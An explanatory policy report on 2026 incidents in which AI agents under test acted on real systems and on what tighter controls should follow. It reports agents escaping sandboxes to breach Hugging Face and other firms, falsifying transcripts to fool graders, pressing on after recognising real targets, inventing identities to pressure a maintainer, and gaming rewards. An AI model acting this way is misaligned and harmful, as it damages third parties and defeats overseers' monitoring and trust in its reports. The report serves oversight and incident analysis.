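# Whether AI systems that behave unexpectedly in testing should face tighter control of development and access

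## What is being decided, and by whom

AI developers test their models before release, and often during training, to learn what the models can do and how they behave. In 2026 several developers disclosed that frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) had acted on real computer systems outside the test while being tested. That raised the question of whether such a result should limit a model's further training or who may use it.

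In November 2026, the Hindustan Times described a cybersecurity test that was connected to the internet by mistake. During the test, Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Someone then had to decide whether fixing the test was enough or whether the model needed tighter control.

### How a frontier model is made and used

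The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the making of a general-purpose model as a series of stages that overlap in practice. The developer collects and cleans data, then begins pre-training, in which the model is fed billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other material. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. These strengths are recorded as numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A restriction on chips or on permission to start can take effect before pre-training begins, but at that point only the behaviour of earlier models can be judged.

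Post-training then shapes the raw model for use. One form is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards what earns a higher score. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They therefore tend to find bad results while they can still change the model, and the natural remedy is more training. An order to stop all training would also prevent this fix, so anyone ordering a stop has to specify which training they mean.

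Tests of dangerous skills usually run in a sandbox, a computing environment with no intended link to outside systems. To see a model's full capabilities, testers often switch off its safeguards, the measures that make a deployed model refuse or block dangerous requests.

A company may use a model that passes testing internally before releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees often use versions that comply with any request, and the company may let a model read its private code, change experimental code or launch training runs, none of which an outside customer's chatbot can do. Restrictions at this stage determine which employees may use the model and what it may access or change.

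A developer can release a model to outsiders in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or programming interface, which allows it to limit or withdraw the service later. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies, so the developer can impose restrictions only before publication.

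All these restrictions are controls on either development or access. A development control limits whether, how or by whom a model may be trained further. An access control limits who may use a finished model, or obtain its weights, and for what. The two overlap when a company uses its newest model internally to write code and run experiments for the next one, because limiting employees' access then also slows development. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside their developers' own companies, and the best-known incident of 2026 fits that prediction. The July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had kept internal, so limits on public access would not have applied to it.

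### Unexpected behaviour and high scores

Unexpected behaviour in testing means a model doing something the test's designers did not authorise. A model that solves a problem in a way nobody foresaw does not meet this definition if it uses only the tools and systems the designers gave it. The definition does not settle who was at fault. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which, according to the Hindustan Times, the models had internet access by mistake. What the models did with that access was still outside the test its designers intended.

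A high score on a dangerous-capability test is different from unexpected behavior. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a mock company. If it succeeds, they have learned what they set out to learn, however alarming, and they could have written down beforehand how they would respond. If the model breaks into a real company along the way, it has done something they were not testing for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this second kind of result, saying that during cybersecurity evaluations the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

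One event can reveal both a model's skill and its disregard for a boundary, as when it reaches a real system. Unexpected behaviour can also occur without a containment failure, which is an event in which a model under test or in training acts on systems outside the environment set for it, whatever the cause. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. In a test, that would count as unexpected behaviour but not as a containment failure.

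### Who can see the result, and who can act on it

The developer has more information and more power to act than anyone else involved. It holds the logs and the weights, and it can stop a test, halt a training run, hold back a release or cut off customers without anyone's permission. In practice, though, the decision may fall to whoever is on duty. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, and the breach came two weeks later.

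An outside evaluator sees what the developer agrees to show. After the breach, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research had unusually close access, working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI could redact material but, except where noted, removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR could publish its findings, but it could not order OpenAI to do anything. No outside evaluator can give a developer orders unless a contract or a law gives its findings that effect.

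Only governments can compel an unwilling developer, where a law gives them the power, but they generally see the least. Internal deployment produces none of the user reports, press coverage or independent research that a product on the market does, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot determine for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. California's and New York's laws, for instance, require developers to summarize the risks from internal use but not to provide the underlying evaluation data. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel developers to provide. They contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

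The federal power to restrict AI in the United States is unsettled. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), reported in December that the president and the large developers had a voluntary accord and that Congress had no consensus about what to require. The leaders of Finland and Norway have called for laws to bar systems that fail safety and control tests from the market. Such laws would control access, but on their own they would leave a developer free to keep training a failed model and to use it in-house.

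### Where the idea came from

The practice of holding a model back predates the incidents. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the rest from smallest to largest over nine months, while four universities and institutes studied misuse, detection and bias. OpenAI's monitoring found some discussion of misuse but minimal evidence of actual misuse.

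OpenAI restricted GPT-2 because it worried about what users might do with it, not because of anything the model did in a test. It had already trained the largest version, so it restricted only access. The restriction did not last long. One group of students published a similar model, partly to show that they could, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy would not stop people who were able to replicate the work. A leak can end a staged release even sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted service in 2022, and whose weights leaked 12 days later.

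*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why hosting a model differs from publishing it. It separates use controls, which govern who may use a system and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from altering the system or building a copy without the limits. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove the developer's restraints, but someone using it through a cloud service cannot, and the developer can later revoke a capability that proves unsafe. Test results that arrive after release can therefore change what users are able to do only if access is still revocable. The paper adds that other bodies could make decisions about access instead of the developer, or governments could regulate them.

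Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in "Coordinated Pausing" (2023), made a test result the trigger. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out the five steps of their scheme:

1. Frontier models undergo evaluations for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses all further training and fine-tuning of that model. It also pauses the development and deployment of similar models and publishes no related research.
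3. Other developers receive notice of the discovery. They too pause work on similar models, stop deploying them and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, there is an investigation of the capabilities, and adequate safety precautions go into place.
5. Developers resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme combines development controls with access controls, and it applies even to companies whose own models have not failed a test. But "failing" means showing a dangerous capability, as measured by a high score. A model with middling scores that got out of its sandbox would not trigger the controls unless someone had already defined that as a failure. "Similar" would also need a definition, and rival companies would have every reason to dispute it.

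Alaga and Schuett offered four versions of a pause. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, each hire the same auditor and promise to pause when it tells them to, or obey a law. Felstead, a lawyer, compares these under American antitrust law. A purely voluntary pause raises little concern. A contract carries considerable risk, since competitors who agree to curtail research and supply look much like a cartel restricting output. The shared auditor arrangement has an arguable defence. A law would bind every developer without antitrust risk, but a legislature would have to pass it.

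*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) covers models already in customers' hands. It lists five kinds of restriction: on particular users, on how often people may use the model, on its capabilities or features, on the purposes it may serve, and complete shutdown. It also sets out a procedure borrowed from cybersecurity, in which the developer prepares triggers and assigns authority in advance, monitors the model, acts, and then reviews what went wrong before restoring service. Both the restrictions and the procedure assume that the developer still controls access. Microsoft had earlier withdrawn its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta its model Galactica within three days, but these are limited precedents because few customers had come to depend on either.

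One of their invented cases comes close to the events of 2026. A publicly released model working on a user's research task takes computing power from other users without permission. The head of the security team shuts it down before dawn without waking the chief executive, and the company then cancels its planned fine-tuning runs. It also urges other developers not to release any new model trained with more than 70% of the computing power used to train this one until someone has designed a test for such behaviour. The unauthorised action leads the company to tighten control of both access and development, and to ask competitors to do the same.

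Some companies have adopted versions of this idea. Twelve published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and some frameworks include a promise to stop development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to measures that include "delaying or pausing development in the worst case" once a risk passes a "red-line". The graders gave this commitment a score of 25% and wanted it to specify an explicit threshold for pausing and how much mitigation would be enough to end the pause.

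The first large practical tests of the idea came in 2026, when developers had containment failures of their own to answer.

Anyone deciding what to do after such a failure first has to establish what happened, because the fix for a model that had internet access by mistake differs from the fix for one that got past working barriers. They then have to judge whether the behaviour is evidence of a flaw in the test, a habit the model picked up in training, or a capability that would be dangerous elsewhere. They need some answer to that before they can weigh the reasons for tighter control against its drawbacks, and choose a restriction and the conditions for lifting it. If the developer will not impose the restriction itself, the next question is whether any government has the legal power to do so. The last question is whether anyone can enforce it on companies that train such models and on people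 who already have a copy.

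## Establishing what happened in the test

Anyone judging whether a test result justifies a restriction needs answers to seven questions about the test.

1. What task did the testers set? If they told a model to attack a mock company, they gave it permission to do things that would be alarming during a spreadsheet task.
2. What did they tell the model about its limits? If they told it that it had no internet access, it may treat a real website as part of the exercise.
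3. Which safeguards had they switched off? The result applies directly only to versions that run without those safeguards, though these may include the versions employees use.
4. Did the barriers around the test work as intended? A model that got past working barriers has shown that it can, and better paperwork will not change that.
5. Which outside systems did the model touch, and who owns them?
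6. What harm followed? It can fall on people the model never targeted, and the owner of a system may not know at first what is missing.
7. Who noticed, and when? A developer that catches a failure within minutes can stop it. One that hears about it from the victim cannot count on its monitoring to make the next test safe.

METR wants companies to go further and log serious incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wants them to investigate the worst incidents to find the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do that work or at least review it. Investigators would first need the seven answers, because what an action means depends on what the testers had asked for.

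### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of 11 to 13 July 2026 is the best documented of the year's cases. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The models ran as agents, using tools and working through many steps without a person directing each one. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data, called a flag, to prove it had broken into a target program. OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure. The maintainers of ExploitGym were not involved, according to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

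The instructions, which METR examined, told each agent to use one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it got the flag any other way. Many agents could not do this because the specified flaw was not enough to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Once an agent found the improvised message board, it also received requests and assignments from other agents, and METR thinks it may have taken these as orders.

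OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automated review that come with OpenAI's products. In experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure outside the task. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and nobody outside the company has reported checking them. METR did not investigate whether the classifiers would have stopped the attack, but it thought they would probably have blocked many of the actions. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

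The barriers are harder to classify. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents reached it by exploiting flaws in a shared internal service that supplied them with software. The service's maker had not known about these flaws. In late June, agents had already taken administrator control of the same service. OpenAI rebuilt it on 5 and 6 July, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI therefore had some reason to doubt the barrier before the breach, even though the flaw the agents used next was new.

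METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent of them took part. But of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Either proportion alone would give a misleading picture of the risk.

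Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took credentials, read private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored files in an account belonging to a user of another company, which OpenAI does not name, and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider. Modal says its own platform was unharmed. Separately, agents attacked OpenAI's research systems, and on 19 July they read 956 stored secrets there, including keys to other internal services.

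Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. The disclosure does not mention the four code repositories that appear in OpenAI's report, published almost six weeks later. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

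### Who noticed the breach, and when

OpenAI had warnings for weeks. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. The next sign was the 27 June alert, after which on-call staff let the test continue. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the shared service offline. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service. They repaired it, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point or understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

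Hugging Face caught the breach before OpenAI did. Its monitoring, which uses language models to sort real threats from daily noise, flagged the intrusion, and its staff cut off the intruder's access on 13 July. The company could tell from the pattern of activity that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose it was. It announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, asking whether its own data was safe.

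The agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems finally alerted the company on 19 July. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems and five days after Hugging Face's announcement. The link might have taken longer to find if the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems that weekend.

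It is also unclear what ended most of the activity. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, but does not know what it was. OpenAI has not said that anyone there stopped the attack on purpose.

Hugging Face, the victim, wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried frontier models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. On 27 July it published a minute-by-minute timeline. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical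 timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline runs from 9 to 13 July and covers about 17,600 actions. OpenAI dates the compromise itself from 11 July, so any figure for how long detection took should give the start date it uses.

### Which facts have independent support

METR and Redwood based their findings on a copy of the message board, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and conversations with nine researchers, all of which OpenAI provided. To check whether the transcripts were reasonably complete, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

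Their counts of agents and messages, their reading of the instructions and their sequence of events from 8 to 13 July are therefore independent, but they rely on evidence from the company under investigation. OpenAI also set the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, but that virtually everything it read dated from 7 July or later. Starting on 7 July leaves out most of the missed warnings and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it.

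Hugging Face's logs support OpenAI's account of the intrusion. Hugging Face recorded the intrusion before it knew who was behind it, and its investigation found an OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had found. The public depends on OpenAI for information about events inside the company. This information includes the alerts in May, June and July, what staff understood at the time, and OpenAI's statement that it never intended to release the main model. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but a company working for OpenAI is not an independent investigator. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI's monitoring is good enough to let testing resume would be relying mostly on OpenAI's own account of that monitoring.

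METR found that the agents had also faked entries in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes that METR noticed were small, obvious trials, but it points out that better ones would be harder to notice. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI meant other logs or did not count the cases that METR found. Someone should find out which before relying on transcripts in the next investigation.

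There was too much material for people to read, with many transcripts running to millions of words and word fragments. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They caught these agents making errors and describing malicious actions too charitably, and could not rule out deliberate deception, so METR's more precise percentages are best taken as estimates.

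The investigation's independence is disputed. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong praised the investigators but called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and wanted a law requiring this after serious incidents. METR writes that it took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but acknowledges that while drafting and editing it was conscious that a harsh experience might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions. Even so, an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of access.

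### Anthropic's four cases

Nothing at Anthropic had raised an alarm when OpenAI made its disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its old test records because of what had happened at OpenAI. The review started on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. By the next day Anthropic had found six runs in which its models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

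The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional network and find hidden information. Anthropic ran them with Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. But the models did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions.

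In four of the six runs, Opus 4.7 mistook a real business for its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model wrote at some point in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued. Anthropic's July account does not mention the deleted records that the Hindustan Times reported in November, so the harm may have been greater than the first disclosure suggested.

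In the fifth run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware. The company had not been the model's target, but the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one organisation's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

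Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, notified Irregular on 27 July and published on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A search of old records can find such cases, but only in the records it covers. SecurityWeek reports that the first review missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September and, according to Reuters, had by then notified everyone affected. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by that date Anthropic had also widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

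Anthropic's rate of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, can't safely be compared with OpenAI's figures, although it looks far better, because Anthropic's total covers many different tests. The relevant figure is how often a model attacked something real when it had an open connection and could see a real system, and Anthropic has not published it. All the details of what the models did come from Anthropic. METR was still investigating in September, and Irregular had begun its own inquiry.

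Cases involving models from Meta and Google also occurred at Irregular. When several developers use the same evaluator, an investigator should check whether the evaluator's tests for other clients had the same fault before treating each case as separate evidence about a model.

### Failures in training, and plans that go no further

Models can also bypass restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported in September that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past a filter on internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. For an event in training, an eighth question is whether the model was rewarded for what it did. If it was, training has made the behaviour more likely.

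OpenAI's technical report includes two examples. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It tried and failed to break into the shared software service to fetch them. Another agent had to give a post on a mock social network a particular time stamp, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. Neither task involved hacking, so switched-off cybersecurity safeguards and an invitation to attack cannot explain what these agents did.

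It is unclear why the agent never ran the email scripts that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. The agent may have dropped the plan, a safeguard may have blocked it, or the session may have ended. Only the first explanation would be reassuring about the model, though the second would show that the safeguard worked.

| Case | Setting and cause | Outside systems touched | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
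| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Test; agents got past the barriers | Hugging Face; an account at an unnamed company; a customer's application on Modal | Breach 11–13 July; Hugging Face's announcement 16 July; OpenAI's alert 19 July, link found 20 July, disclosure 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Tests with Irregular; internet open by mistake | Three organisations; 15 systems ran the malicious package | Earliest in April; found 24 July; disclosed 30 July |
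| Anthropic, fourth incident | Test; internet open by mistake | One third party's system | January; found in August; disclosed 9 September |
| OpenAI training run | Training; agent got past a filter | An outside chatbot | 20 September |
| OpenAI email scripts | Agent wrote scripts and never ran them | None | Disclosed 18 November |
| Medicare portal | A test result only if a test or training run was under way | A Medicare portal | 18 June; notification 10 September |

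### The Medicare portal and the length of delays

The Medicare portal case belongs in the table as a contrast. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for older people. If a model reached the portal during a test or a training run, that was a containment failure like the others. If it was doing a job for a user, it was not being tested, and a rule that restricts models after bad test results would not apply. The remedy would then be to change how the developer supervises a product already in use. An investigator has to establish the setting before asking any of the seven questions.

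The case dates from 18 June, and notification came 84 days later, on 10 September. For comparison, OpenAI told Hugging Face of its models' likely involvement nine days after OpenAI's agents first ran code there. Anthropic began notifying organisations three days after finding its first incidents, but more than two months after the earliest one happened.

A delay of 84 days between an event and its notification can mean that nobody noticed for most of that time, or that someone noticed early and kept quiet. Late discovery suggests weak monitoring, which a developer can improve before it tests again. Silence after an early discovery is a reason not to let the developer decide on restrictions. Readers can tell which happened only if the incident report gives the date of discovery as well as the dates of the event and the notification.

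## Judging what the behaviour is evidence of

Once investigators know what a model did, they can still disagree about why, and the right response depends on the answer. There are four main explanations for a containment failure:

- The test environment was faulty.
- The model pursued its assigned task too persistently.
- The model has a general disposition to disregard limits.
- The behaviour appeared only because the testers had switched the safeguards off.

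More than one explanation can be true of the same incident. But they call for different remedies, and testers can often tell them apart by changing one thing and rerunning the test.

### Telling the explanations apart

A faulty test environment lets a model reach things it should not, or gives it wrong information about its limits. Anthropic's four cases had both faults, because the models had a live internet connection and the testers had told them they did not. To check whether the environment caused the behaviour, testers can repair it and repeat the test many times. If the model then stays within its limits, the tests need fixing and there is little reason to restrict the model. Faults occur even when evaluators are looking for them. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the journalist Mathur described a set-up error at the UK AI Security Institute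 (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Because of the error, two OpenAI models started further inside a simulated network than AISI intended. AISI had not given the models internet access, so the error could distort the result but could not put anyone outside the test at risk.

An over-persistent model keeps pursuing its goal after it has run out of permitted ways to reach it. To check for this, testers can give it a version of the same task that has a permitted solution. If it breaks the rules only when the task is impossible or very hard, over-persistence is the likelier explanation. The remedy is to change the training so that it rewards the model for reporting that it cannot finish, and never for succeeding by forbidden means. Until the developer has shown that this works, it makes sense to keep the model off long, unsupervised jobs.

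A model with a general disposition to disregard limits would do so even when it had little to gain. It would break them in tasks it could finish by permitted means, in work unrelated to hacking, and when instructions stated them plainly. Such a disposition would justify the broadest restrictions, because fixing one test would not remove it. Internal use would have to be limited as well as release, and training that builds on the model held back until the developer had found the cause. This disposition could explain OpenAI's spreadsheet and mock social network cases, but over-persistence explains them just as well, because neither agent had a permitted way to finish.

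If the behaviour is an artefact of switching safeguards off, it should disappear when testers run the same task with the safeguards on. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI ran a similar check using its production instructions and software, which made attacks on outside infrastructure far rarer. The remedy in that case is to control access, by keeping the safeguards on for ordinary users and employees and letting only a few testers use the unguarded version. However, a safeguard such as a classifier blocks an action without changing the model's tendency to attempt it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers, so good behaviour with safeguards on is a poor argument for publishing the weights.

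The hardest distinction to draw is between over-persistence and a general disposition, because it requires knowing how the model would act elsewhere and what its training rewarded. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reach the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The agreed scope of its own work at OpenAI excluded all of these questions. It is therefore still unclear whether the year's best-documented incident reflected a general disposition, which is the question that matters most for a broad restriction.

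### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR investigated what the agents were trying to achieve. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR concluded that this seemed to be their main motive, rather than stealing answer keys.

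As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out, so the attack was unnecessary even as a way to cheat.

Much of this evidence supports over-persistence as the explanation. METR traces the behaviour to the impossible tasks, which drove agents to search widely for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI called the main model a "highly-persistent internal model". The agents' efforts to falsify records also fit this explanation. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, and in the cases it saw, their stated reason was always to trick the automated scorer. They did not seem interested in altering their written reasoning, even though it would have exposed them to anyone who read it. They are therefore less likely to have been planning to escape human oversight.

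Other findings are harder to explain as agents trying too hard to finish their own tasks. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. METR found that they joined because they expected the research to be useful to the others on the board and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that were likely to make their own task fail, to gather information for the group. One researcher pointed out to METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases. That might explain the behaviour without any general disregard for limits, but METR could not check this within its remit.

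### Flawed tests or disregarded limits

Some people see the breakouts mainly as evidence of flawed evaluations. They argue that the testers set impossible tasks, left connections open and failed to state rules, and that the models did what one would expect of systems that work hard at a goal. Jeffrey Ladish, head of the research group Palisade Research, disagrees and thinks the models knew the limits and ignored them.

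Resolving the disagreement depends on what a model had reason to believe when it acted. Anthropic's models had reason to treat everything they could reach as part of the exercise, at least until they concluded otherwise. But ExploitGym's instructions specified which flaw each agent should use, and METR found that agents discussed this constraint at length and went to great effort to get around it. Ladish's view is therefore stronger for the Hugging Face breach than for most of what happened at Anthropic, though Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did carry on after recognising that its target was real.

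The flawed-test view is also a weak reason to leave a model unrestricted. Workplaces are full of impossible assignments, wrong permissions and vague instructions, and a model that respects limits only when its task is set up properly will sooner or later cause harm there. A flaw in the test excuses the model's behaviour only to the extent that it misled the model about the limit.

### AISI's 122 runs

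AISI had its own incident in July 2026, and its data allow a closer look at how often this behaviour occurs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared two simulated networks. Agents running seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and AISI ran the exercise 122 times in all. It switched off the developers' classifiers. It also gave the agents internet access to download tools, so none had to escape from a sandbox. OpenAI adds in its own account of the test that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The instructions did not explain which uses of the open internet were allowed.

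AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations across 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it wrote that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

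Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance alone could plausibly have shifted the result, runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. However, this figure pools seven models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
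| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled rate is not a good estimate for any of the models, and AISI could have halved it by running the well-behaved ones more often. The intervals in the table were also calculated as if the runs were independent, which they were not, so the real uncertainty is wider. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and AISI says the 19 actions arose primarily from one agent's sustained activity.

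The report gives some support to all four explanations. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds, which points to a faulty environment and over-persistence. But some agents behaved the same way in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, which a faulty task cannot explain. Switching off the classifiers cannot be the full explanation either, because AISI tested the other five models under the same conditions and none of them behaved this way, though some may have lacked the skill. AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

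### The September simulation

AISI later tested for similar behaviour in a simulation, where it could do no harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra this way before its public release, again with the classifiers off. Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The article does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

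AISI then changed the instructions to confine Astra to a list of local systems, but the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Unclear instructions therefore cannot explain all of the behaviour. Determining how much they do explain would require knowing how often the attacks occurred after the change.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking suggests the model recognised a limit. A useful follow-up would be to reply with a clear refusal. If Astra then stopped, having a person approve risky steps might be enough restriction. If it went ahead anyway, that would be much stronger evidence that it tends to disregard limits.

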